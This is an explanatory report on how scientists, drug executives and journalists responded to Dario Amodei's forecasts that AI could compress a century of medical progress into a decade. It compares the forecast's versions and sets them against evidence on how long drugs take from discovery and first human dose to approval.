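# How scientists and commentators answered Dario Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in ten years

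## What did Amodei forecast, and on what grounds?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, and since 2024 he has argued in public that AI could make medicine advance about ten times as fast as it otherwise would. He returned to the argument on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq after an offering worth about $81.3 billion. He spoke about AI's possible benefits and risks before he rang the opening bell, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Indian news agency ANI quoted him in webindia123's *Dario Amodei says Anthropic will not bend to business, political pressure* (2026) as saying that AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade".

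This Nasdaq forecast depends on AI being "sufficiently powerful" and working "in concert with humans". Amodei then cautioned that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* He expects AI to speed up those slow steps substantially as well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026), Anthropic shared the remarks itself and the technology site TechCrunch published a transcript, so the wording does not rest on reporters' notes alone.

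The evidence he offered that day came from researchers who use Claude. He said people working in protein folding (how a protein's chain takes up its working shape), drug design, cancer genetics and clinical trial administration were finding that Claude let them do research in a fraction of the time it took a few years ago. Reports of this kind concern single tasks. If a geneticist finishes an analysis in a day instead of a month, the treatment arrives a month sooner only if nothing else was holding the project up. Amodei also spoke of his father, who died a few years before treatment of his disease improved sharply (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*).

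Some coverage attributed more to the speech than the quotations support. According to Newpost.gr's *Αμοντέι* (2026), a Greek report of 21 November, Amodei described a future in which cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness could disappear within the same ten years. The report offers no quotation for this, and the passages in webindia123 and Open Magazine contain no promise about any named disease. All three illnesses appear in a video that Anthropic released to investors nine days before the listing, so the Greek newsroom most likely combined the video with the speech.

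### The earlier versions

The forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay that Amodei posted on his website in October 2024. It was public by 12 October, when a blogger quoted its central passage in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). Amodei predicted that AI would allow people to "compress the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

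The 5 to 10 years run from the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI, not from October 2024. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment remotely and give people instructions. Its developer can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

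By June 2026, Amodei still placed powerful AI in the future. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he called it likely if scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power. Amodei says they predict a steady exponential rise in general cognitive ability and have over a decade of evidence behind them. The best-known measurements cover only how accurately a model predicts text, so his timing also assumes that better prediction will keep leading to better scientific work.

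Later versions of the forecast left out parts of this framework. Amodei used the phrase "compressed 21st century" again in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He spoke there of a tenfold speed-up if AI worked with leading scientists, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He added that AI might help to find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan.

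In 2026 he said that AI could cure most major diseases within about 5 to 10 years. The date is uncertain. 凤凰网 places the statement in a personal essay of September, while other reports point to August. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that he wrote on social media on 15 August that the best answer to AI's critics would be "actually curing cancer" and other diseases. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) covered his views on the same subject a day later. The phrase about curing cancer sets a goal without a deadline, so September is the better date for the 5-to-10-year claim, though it depends on one second-hand report.

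Amodei made the strongest version of the forecast in Anthropic's roadshow video, a pitch to investors before a share sale. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The video runs for about 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). 凤凰网 reported on it by late afternoon on 11 November in Beijing, before dawn in New York, which is consistent with a US release on 10 November.

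Journalists' versions of the statement varied in strength. TechSpot's headline presented it as a promise to eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's. 凤凰网 wrote that the diseases "may" become a thing of the past if people apply AI properly. EconoTimes gave the mildest paraphrase in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), writing that the four diseases could stop being major unsolved challenges for medicine.

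| Version | Wording | Deadline | Starting point | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years | Arrival of powerful AI | Powerful AI arrives and "everything goes *right*" |
| Statement of 2026, probably September | AI could cure most major diseases | 5 to 10 years | Date of the statement | None in the account by 凤凰网 |
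| Roadshow statement, 10 November 2026 | Four kinds of disease will be "relics of the past" | Less than 10 years | Date of the statement | People apply AI properly, according to 凤凰网 |
| Nasdaq forecast, 19 November 2026 | A century of scientific and medical progress | 10 years | No date; the AI must first be "sufficiently powerful" | AI works with humans; experiments and trials still take time |

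The numbers look similar from row to row, but the forecasts have different starting points. On the June 2026 estimate, powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the 2024 forecast would fall due between mid-2032 and mid-2038. The roadshow statement falls due before November 2036, no matter when powerful AI arrives. EconoTimes noted this difference two days after the video, pointing out that the essay had made the timeline conditional on powerful AI emerging first. The Nasdaq forecast has no due date until someone decides that AI has become sufficiently powerful.

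The Nasdaq forecast is also a little broader than the essay's, covering "scientific and medical progress" rather than just biology and medicine. Major results in mathematics or physics over the decade would therefore count towards the Nasdaq forecast but do little to fulfil the essay's.

### A faster pace and the end of a disease

The essay's main prediction and the Nasdaq forecast both compare the pace of progress with AI to what it would have been without AI. Fifty years of progress in five is a tenfold speed-up, and so is a hundred years in ten. Pairing the ends of the two ranges the other way gives speed-ups of fivefold (50 years in 10) and twentyfold (100 years in 5), so "tenfold" is the middle of a fairly broad estimate.

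A claim about speed is hard to check because nobody will see what biologists would have achieved by 2126 without AI. The roadshow statement is much easier to test, since people can see whether cancer and heart disease are still causing large numbers of deaths in late 2036.

The roadshow statement also requires two assumptions beyond the Nasdaq forecast. The first is that another century of ordinary research would have ended all four kinds of disease, and the second is that the resulting treatments would reach patients within the same decade. The last hundred years of medicine brought antibiotics, most of today's vaccines, chemotherapy and organ transplants. Doctors eradicated smallpox and greatly reduced the death rate from heart disease in rich countries, but heart disease is still the world's leading cause of death. Another century of progress in ten years could likewise do enormous good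 without ending any of the four.

Amodei does argue for something like the first assumption. The 2024 essay makes forecasts for particular diseases as well as a general one. The phrase "relics of the past" applies one label to cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, but as EconoTimes noted, the essay describes different goals for them.

The label is vague. It could mean that nobody gets the disease any more, as with smallpox. It could also mean that doctors can cure nearly everyone who gets it, or only that medicine no longer considers the problem unsolved, which is close to the paraphrase in EconoTimes. These outcomes can be decades apart. Tuberculosis became a relic long ago in the last and mildest sense, because doctors have been able to cure most cases with antibiotics since the middle of the twentieth century. It still kills more than a million people a year, largely because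 many patients are diagnosed late or never get the drugs.

### How a medicine reaches patients

Both kinds of claim depend on the steps that most new medicines go through. The first is choosing a drug target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the medicine is meant to act on. Statins, for example, block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. Researchers find targets by studying what goes wrong in a disease. They may not learn for years that they chose the wrong one, because a drug can act on its target exactly as intended and still not help the patient.

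Chemists and biologists then look for a compound that acts on the target. They usually make and test many versions to find one that is potent, lasts long enough in the body and does not act on other molecules. The compound they choose to develop is the drug candidate. In the preclinical stage, they study it in cells and animals to look for toxic effects and work out a safe first dose for people.

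Human testing normally comes in three phases:

- **Phase 1** involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and concerns safety and dose. Cancer drugs usually go to patients from the start.
- **Phase 2** involves up to a few hundred patients and looks for first signs of benefit.
- **Phase 3** compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Its main result is an endpoint fixed in advance, such as survival.

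The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. After approval, doctors can prescribe the drug. Candidates can fail at any stage, and after a failure in Phase 2 or 3, researchers often go back to look for another target.

The four research areas Amodei named at Nasdaq belong to different stages of this path. Cancer genetics mostly helps with finding targets. Protein folding helps with that and with drug design, which produces candidates. Trial administration covers the paperwork, recruitment and record-keeping of Phases 1 to 3. So AI is already at work near both ends of the path. But none of the four areas shortens the time a drug needs to act in a patient's body, or the time doctors need to see whether the patient lives longer. Open Magazine expressed the same reservation, that faster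 research does not automatically lead to an approved treatment.

### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei's argument for the forecast, in his 2024 essay, starts from the supply of researchers. A million copies of powerful AI, each thinking at ten times human speed, would do the mental work of ten million very able people. The copies could work on unrelated problems or cooperate on one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind AI that does a biologist's whole job, rather than mainly analysing data for human scientists. That job includes choosing the question, designing the experiment, telling people or robots how to carry it out and inventing new ways to measure things.

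Amodei thinks biology advances mostly through major discoveries, not slow accumulation. This matters because adding researchers would not help much if every small result had to wait for the one before. He estimates that a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of all progress. Many are tools or techniques that thousands of other scientists then use, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes, or CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a way of editing genes. He argues that if AI could make discoveries of this rank ten times as often, most of the rest of biology and medicine would follow.

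Amodei gives several reasons for believing that a shortage of talented researchers limits such discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people more than once, which suggests to him skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 more years to see that they could use it as a general gene-editing tool. Successful projects were also often small and unfashionable, so lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. And since many discoveries do not depend on one another, a large workforce could pursue them at the same time.

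These are good reasons to think that intelligence matters a great deal, but they don't separate its effect from that of other advantages. Scientists with one famous result also get better equipment, more money and stronger students, which make a second result more likely. Progress on CRISPR also depended on data. Researchers worked out what the system was for only in 2005, after they found that pieces of its DNA matched the DNA of viruses, and they could find those matches because databases of sequenced genomes had grown large enough. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked some of that data. Nobody knows how much of the 25-year delay AI could have removed, but it was probably a good part, since the last step from known mechanism to editing tool was largely a matter of seeing the possibility and testing it.

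The last part of the argument explains why the speed-up stops at about tenfold. Amodei argues that progress depends on how much each extra bit of intelligence achieves once other things run short. He rejects both the idea that very intelligent machines would transform the world within days and the idea that outside constraints would leave them with little to add. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, good data are scarce, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and habits also slow people down. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust", he wrote. Two years later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) highlighted that line in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* as a reminder of these physical limits.

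Suppose a round of research takes nine weeks of reading, planning and analysis and one week of waiting for cells to grow. AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would cut the nine weeks to less than a day, but the week of waiting would remain. The round would take about 1.1 weeks, roughly nine times as fast as before. If the work and the waiting each took five weeks, the same AI would only about double the speed. For any single line of research, the gain depends far more on the share of time spent waiting than on how fast the AI thinks.

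Running many projects at once gets around part of this problem. Throughput (the number of discoveries or treatments produced per year) can rise while latency (the time one idea takes to go from discovery to approved treatment) stays the same. Amodei relies on this difference. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Some experiments have to follow others, however many researchers there are. Parallel work also needs laboratories, animals, materials and trained staff, which a million copies of an AI model don't provide. Amodei answers that intelligence can ease these limits over time, for instance by designing better equipment and faster experiments. That is plausible, but building and installing the equipment would take up part of the same decade.

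The figure of ten is therefore Amodei's judgement about how these forces balance, and he did not derive it from a model or a data set. He called his predictions guesses, "at least educated and useful" ones, and wrote that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong". He also hoped that a group of specialists would write a better version. The guess applies primarily to discoveries. For patients to feel a tenfold speed-up within ten years, the steps from candidate to approval must keep pace, so the forecast also depends on his argument that AI can make clinical trials much shorter.

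## Who answered, and which statement were they answering?

Most of the doctors and drug makers who answered Amodei were responding to the roadshow statement of 10 November, not the later Nasdaq forecast, and a few had spoken before Anthropic released the roadshow video. Their verdicts are therefore limited evidence against the Nasdaq forecast. For example, a cardiologist who thinks nobody will cure Alzheimer's by 2036 has not said how much faster medicine could move.

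### Before the roadshow

In early November, The Wall Street Journal published an article in which drug company executives tried to lower expectations that AI would soon cure disease. *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), a digest carried by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 on 5 November, includes three of them. Pascal Soriot, the chief executive of AstraZeneca, said that disease and biology are complicated and that it may be a little early to say AI will cure cancer. George Yancopoulos, the president and chief scientific officer of Regeneron, said more firmly that he did not expect AI to miraculously arrive and tell researchers what to do, or to turn 15 years into 5. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, rejected the idea that AI will cure 90% of human diseases, citing his company's disappointing experience with about 50 AI firms.

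Soriot objected mildly, and only to the timing. The digest gives his words in Chinese, so the original English may have been somewhat milder or stronger. Yancopoulos made a more specific claim about cutting latency from 15 years to 5. He could be right and AI could still raise throughput. But if latency stayed near 15 years, projects that start in late 2026 would reach patients around 2041, about five years too late to fit the roadshow statement.

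All three men help run companies that sell medicines, and a newcomer that could find cures very quickly would threaten that business. They have also spent years watching promising compounds fail, which is a good reason for caution. The industry's financial interests are mixed, because drug makers are buying AI too. Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi have formed partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, according to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), another Chinese report of 5 November.

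It is less clear whom the executives were answering. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and founded the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, also made such a forecast, saying in 2025 that AI might end all disease within about ten years. The digest presents the executives' remarks as replies to a general story about AI curing disease and does not connect Soriot or Yancopoulos with Amodei in particular.

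Reports differ on which claim Leiden was dismissing. 金融界 wrote that it was Amodei's statement in September that curing most human diseases within 5 to 10 years is possible. That article carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so it is weak evidence, though it adds some support for dating Amodei's statement to September rather than August. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, wrote instead that Leiden's words "complete BS" referred to claims that AI could cure 90% of diseases within seven years. 东方财富网 also has the 90% figure, so Leiden probably had it in mind, but it does not match any of Amodei's known statements. Leiden or the Journal's reporter may have been loosely paraphrasing "most diseases" in "5 to 10 years", or the claim may have come from somebody else.

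Leiden cannot have been answering the roadshow video. 金融界 published its report at 10:33 a.m. on 5 November in Beijing, when it was still the evening of 4 November in New York, and Anthropic released the video six days later. Some coverage obscured this order. Shrivastav quoted the roadshow statement and related forecasts by Hassabis and Elon Musk in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, published in India's Free Press Journal on 11 November, then wrote that Leiden had dismissed "these projections". A day later, Ramesh also placed Leiden's remark below the roadshow statement, but named the different claim that Leiden was rejecting. Leiden would probably have been no less critical of the video, but that is a guess.

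### After the roadshow statement

The roadshow statement reached many scientists through two posts on X. On 10 November an account called NIK posted a clip, commenting that Anthropic's chief executive predicts the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". By the next day the health journalist Meg Tirrell had quoted Amodei's own sentence and asked, "What do you think, bio folks?" NIK's word "cured" is more definite than Amodei's "relics of the past", and NIK also left out his "I think". People who watched the clip could hear the original wording, but some of them answered the claim about cures.

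Eric Topol responded within five hours of NIK's post. He wrote that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible", though he wished it would come true. Topol is a cardiologist known for his research on using AI in health care, and he considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Hassabis has made much the same forecast as Amodei. Topol added in the same post that he was very optimistic about what AI will do for health. A general distrust of AI or dislike of the field's leaders therefore can't explain his objection.

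The word "all" matters in Topol's verdict. He could expect cures for many cancers by 2036 and still call the roadshow statement impossible, because it covers four kinds of disease and would be false if even one remained common. If each of the four had an even chance of a cure by then, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of curing all four would be about 6%. The true figure would be higher, since the same AI would drive progress on each disease, but an optimist about AI could still reject the statement.

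Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister and a physician by training, also called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years, as *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 12 November. His list in that report leaves out heart disease. This may only be an abbreviation, but heart disease is also the only one of the four for which medicine already has highly effective ways to prevent deaths.

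Constantin also summarised a Business Insider article of 11 November, for which Truman Dickerson gathered objections from doctors and a biotech executive. Journalists and scientists were reading the same posts on X that day, so some of the critics in Dickerson's article may have already replied there. Adding up the critics across reports could count the same person twice.

These critics were all answering Amodei's stronger spoken claim, and none disputed the more careful version that Anthropic put in writing. Constantin quoted a letter to investors in which the company's seven co-founders wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The passage has no deadline and leaves out mental illness.

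### The replies on X

Many of the X posts are known from one blog post of 12 November, Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of the AI industry. These are the replies he reproduced that gave a view on the forecast from inside medicine or drug development, or offered figures about it:

| Person and date | Work, as stated in the post or by Marcus | Verdict | Reason |
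|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Law, 11 November | Not stated | "hyperbolic BS"; AI will likely bring a few better drugs slightly faster | Data exist for less than 1% of biology, and drugs need 5 to 8 years in the clinic |
| Dave Ricks, 11 November | Chairman and chief executive of Eli Lilly | "not likely" | Gaps in biological knowledge and the need for randomised trials |
| "masterlongevity", 11 November | Anonymous account | "a definite no", unless the drugs are already in trials or close to them | The 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of 10 years from first human use to approval, and a mean of 14 |
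| Stephen Davis, 11 November | Cancer biologist in the drug industry | "BS" | None given |
| Rod Wong, 11 November | Medical doctor and self-described "AI bull" | Development will get much shorter, but some steps must stay | Mouse experiments, manufacturing, talks with the regulator and clinical work |
| Nicolas Kirchuk, 12 November | Chief executive of a precision oncology company | "very hard" | A drug that enters trials today reaches patients in the 2030s |

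The six agree that Amodei's deadline is too early, but they expect different things from AI. Law foresees a small improvement and Wong a large one. Kirchuk thinks it realistic that advanced cancer will become a chronic disease, as HIV has. That would be one of the largest advances in the history of medicine, and it would count heavily toward the Nasdaq forecast. But it would not make cancer a relic of the past in the ordinary sense, since HIV still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, decades after effective drugs became available. Kirchuk's reply is therefore evidence against the roadshow statement but, if anything, mildly favourable to the idea of much faster progress.

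Kirchuk's reason is also less decisive than it sounds. The 2030s include the six years before the roadshow deadline, so a drug entering trials now could arrive in time. The anonymous account explicitly allowed for this exception. For the statement to come true by ordinary routes, most of the cures would already have to be in human trials or very close to them.

The prediction about mental illness drew a different kind of objection. Alheli Picazo, another of the people Marcus quoted, wrote that this is "not how mental illness works", and Marcus himself called a cure within the decade "absolute fantasy". They object partly to the idea of a cure, since mental illness covers conditions as different as schizophrenia, depression and anorexia, and their causes include people's circumstances as well as their biology. Shortening drug trials to a few months would not solve that problem.

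Marcus's selection is not a survey of scientific opinion. He had just published an essay on why he would not touch Anthropic's shares, and he introduced several posts as his favourites among those comparing Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. He had little reason to include a biologist who agreed with Amodei in an article with that headline. He reproduced around a dozen posts, while NIK's clip alone had drawn about 1,290 replies. Two of the replies he chose, by Davis and Kirchuk, had fewer than 200 views each, so he was not simply picking the most prominent ones.

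The posts still have value as arguments, because Law, Wong and Kirchuk gave reasons that others can check, whatever Marcus's motive for quoting them. Ricks and Topol also carry weight because of who they are. Ricks runs one of the world's largest drug companies, and he has money at stake in both AI and conventional research. 金融界 reported that Lilly and the chip maker Nvidia plan to invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics. But the selection doesn't show whether 60% or 99% of researchers in the field would call the roadshow statement unrealistic.

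Parts of the press wrote as though the whole profession had answered. *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026), published on 12 November in Redacción Médica, a Spanish newspaper for health professionals, has the scientific community reply in its headline with "señora, suélteme el brazo", a joking way to tell someone to let go of your arm. TechSpot called the statement Amodei's "latest wild prediction". Ramesh's more restrained description, that the forecast reflects the possibilities Amodei sees in AI and is not an established medical timeline, fits the evidence better than either the mockery or the promise.

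### After the Nasdaq debut

The verdict "impossible" does not apply to the Nasdaq forecast, which names no disease and sets no fixed date. The critics' reasons are still relevant, because a century of progress in a decade is harder to achieve if trials take years and much of biology is unknown. How much harder depends on how far AI can shorten trials and fill the gaps in knowledge. Few of the replies on X tried to estimate this.

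Few experts answered the new wording. The coverage of 19 and 20 November came mostly from reporters, who described the speech and added cautions. Open Magazine pointed out that Amodei was claiming only that AI could speed up parts of the research, not that it had already produced a century's worth of medical advances. Singh, in the same magazine, was sympathetic and concentrated on the story about Amodei's father. Singh wrote that by telling it, Amodei had given the public a way to judge what Anthropic does with its billions. That is a reasonable test of the company, but it doesn't address whether tenfold progress is plausible.

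The nearest thing to an expert reply came from Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis. The Financial Times published his views on 23 November, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！* (2026). Narasimhan does not accept that AI will cure cancer in 5 to 10 years. The next day, 赵 (2026) reported in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* that he thinks it will take ten years just to cut the development of a drug by four years. He argued that technology companies treat medicine as an engineering problem, although Novartis estimates that people understand only about 5% of what goes on in the human body.

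Narasimhan also gave numbers. He expects the average time to develop a drug to fall from 12 years to 8 over the next decade. He hopes that the share of candidates that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. On those figures, a company that takes 100 candidates into human trials would get 12 medicines instead of 8, each about four years sooner. To get 80 medicines, ten times as many as now, it would have to test about 670 candidates. Approved drugs are only one measure of medical progress, and one great medicine can matter more than ten ordinary ones. But raising the success rate by half and cutting development time by a third would still fall far short of the tenfold speed-up that Amodei has in mind.

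Reports of his position differ. Stenlund's *Novartis vd* (2026) reports his view that AI will "probably" not cure cancer within 5 to 10 years, while ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* (2026) says he rejected the optimistic forecasts outright. In 赵's account, he expects AI's real effect to fall between the hopes of the AI companies and the scepticism of the drug industry. That last account fits best with his own figures, since cutting development time by a third would be a major change for an industry that has failed for decades to get faster.

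Narasimhan is reported to reject the older prediction about curing cancer in 5 to 10 years. Readers could easily take him to be answering Amodei's Nasdaq speech, because ynet and 赵 each quoted it in the same article as his remarks. The Financial Times published those remarks four days after the debut, but he may have made them earlier. According to 赵, Narasimhan also said that he and the AI industry disagree about how long people will need to fill the enormous gaps in their knowledge of the body. That disagreement bears directly on the Nasdaq forecast, because the pace of discovery is central to Amodei's argument.

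Narasimhan also sits on Anthropic's board, which he joined in April 2026 according to 自由時報. Scrip's *Pharma Gains A Seat At The AI Table* treated the appointment as a gain in influence for the drug industry. A director has good reason to want investors to believe in the company's plans, yet he publicly doubted the AI industry's best-known medical promise in the week after the company's shares began trading. That makes his doubts more credible than the same words from a competitor. But he also has an interest in expressing them, because Novartis knows how to run the long trials he considers unavoidable, and most AI companies do not.

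In early December, journalists were still answering the roadshow statement. On 4 December MIT Technology Review called the claim that diseases would become "relics of the past" doubtful on its face, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Review argued mainly that cures on Amodei's timetable are impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. But at that pace, a drug that entered human trials by late 2029 could still meet the ten-year deadline. The argument therefore also assumes that researchers will not have cures for all four kinds of disease ready for testing within about three years. That assumption is very likely correct, but it concerns discovery, where Amodei expects AI to help most.

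The magazine also argued that no technology company has ever built a successful drug company. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November but has yet to begin a human trial. Selling medicines also takes factories, regulatory staff and several thousand salespeople. These are serious obstacles to Anthropic's own drug programmes but weaker objections to the forecast, which could come true if existing drug companies used AI to do the work.

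Pfizer is one of the companies trying to do so. Its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told the magazine that Pfizer already uses AI "for everything", including summaries of thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs. The company wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Boshoff said AI was already helping with that, but "this isn't solved in a day by AI."

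## How long does a medical idea take to become an approved treatment?

The answer depends on when you start counting. A successful drug typically takes about eight years from its first dose in a human to approval, roughly 12 to 15 years from the start of the company's project, and several decades from the first research on the underlying biology. The replies to Amodei don't all measure the same thing. Yancopoulos's figure of 15 years covers a whole project, the anonymous account masterlongevity counted from the first human dose, and Open Magazine wrote only that a treatment can take "years, sometimes decades".

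### From first human dose to approval

In the post that Marcus reproduced, masterlongevity gave a mean of 14 years and a median of 10 for the 20 most recent approvals. Larger studies found shorter times. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) used review documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to measure clinical development times for 405 new drugs that the agency approved between 2010 and 2020. The median was 8.3 years and barely changed over the decade. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) looked at 340 approvals from 2015 to 2022. The median was 7.0 years for drugs in at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development and 8.3 years for the rest.

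The newest figures come from *Accelerating Drug Development*, a paper by Smith, Hart and colleagues at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. They report a median of about 8 years for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding COVID-19 products. They counted to the first approval anywhere in the world, so their figure isn't strictly comparable with the American ones, but it is close to them.

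The tally's median of 10 years is a little high, but a sample of 20 drugs can easily miss the true median by a year or two. The mean of 14 years is harder to explain. For the mean to be 14 when the median is 10, the slower half of the list must have taken at least 18 years on average, which few drugs in the larger studies did. The most likely reason is that the list includes some old compounds that companies dropped and later revived.

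Xanomeline is one such drug. As Dattani and Trefethen explain in their podcast *Hard Drugs*, researchers tested it against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s and noticed that it reduced hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers shelved it. Other scientists later combined it with trospium, which blocks its effects outside the brain, and the FDA approved the pair for schizophrenia in 2024. Xanomeline therefore took about three decades to go from first human dose to approval, but nobody was testing it for much of that time. This is why the median is the better guide to how long testing takes.

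AI might have saved some of those idle years. Trospium was already on sale as a bladder medicine, so someone could have thought of the combination sooner. Trefethen has some hope that AI will find new uses for existing drugs, provided it can access observations in case reports and doctors' notes. Dattani adds that researchers would still have to test each idea in cells, animals and people, and that only a fraction would work.

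Wong and colleagues also give separate figures for groups of diseases, three of which roughly cover the four in the roadshow statement:

| Disease group | Drugs approved, 2015–2022 | Median years, expedited programme | Median years, no expedited programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and blood diseases | 120 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Heart disease, diabetes and high cholesterol | 22 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Neurology and psychiatry | 46 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
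| All diseases | 340 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Expedited drugs were slower for heart disease, but that result rests on only eight such drugs and may well be chance. Otherwise the groups are fairly similar. Law's estimate of 5 to 8 years in the clinic therefore looks about right, perhaps slightly optimistic. But most of these drugs were improvements on existing treatments, not cures, and the studies leave out every candidate that failed, so they show only how long approval takes once a company has a drug that works.

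Some drugs get through much faster. The lung cancer drug osimertinib took 984 days from entering human testing to its first approval, according to Brown and colleagues. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug from Leiden's company Vertex, took 1,043 days, while the company's earlier drugs for the disease had each needed more than 2,000. Vertex had learned how to run trials in cystic fibrosis and what the regulator would accept. So three years is possible under the present system, but Smith and colleagues describe anything under five as an exceptional outlier. (The next section takes up why trials usually last longer.)

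### From the start of a project

There is less good evidence on how long the work before the first human dose takes. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of 13.5 years from a start-up's first financing to approval, of which the human stage took 7.9. Biologics are medicines, such as antibodies, made in living cells.

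That study covers only nine companies and counts from each company's first financing round, which only roughly marks the start of a project. At least a quarter of the drugs had entered human trials before that round. Still, the study's figure of 13.5 years falls between Narasimhan's 12 and Yancopoulos's 15. Together, the three figures suggest that the work before the first human dose adds roughly four to seven years.

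### From the first discovery

A drug takes decades to reach approval only if the count begins with the science behind it. In *Timelines of translational science*, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) examined 138 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014 and counted the scientific papers published each year on each drug's target. The number of papers on a subject often follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then exponentially, then slowly again. They took the start of the exponential growth as the beginning of research and considered the field "established" when that growth ended. The curve fitted the targets of 102 of the drugs.

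Half of those targets had a starting date of 1974 or earlier. The median time from start to approval was 36 years, of which about 28 passed before the first human trial. None of the drugs won approval before its field was established. Drugs that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in them, compared with 8.5 years for drugs that entered later.

These dates depend heavily on the method. For the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor, the starting date is 1976, about a decade before scientists discovered the protein it acts on. Other researchers have counted from the first paper to describe a target or a promising compound, and their starting dates for many of the same drugs were on average 12 years later. Studies that count this way find that approval takes about 22 to 25 years. Cancer drugs have taken longer. In *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer*,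 McNamee and Ledley (2017) used the S-curve method and found that drugs designed around a known target and biologics took an average of 44 years from the start of research to the first approval.

Another well-known figure comes from a 2008 paper in *Science* by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. They worked backwards from treatments that at least one very highly cited study had claimed were effective. The median time from the first description of the treatment to that study was 24 years, and the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44 years, according to the passages that the surgeon David Gorski quotes on the website Science-Based Medicine. Their count ends with the highly cited study rather than with approval, and it includes treatments such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before anyone claimed it had large survival benefits. Treatments whose benefits later held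 up had taken about 17 years, compared with 44 for those whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be weaker.

Seventeen years is also the most often quoted time for research to reach medical practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) traced the figure to three estimates that measured different parts of the process. They reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that were comparable. They doubted that a single average was possible or even desirable.

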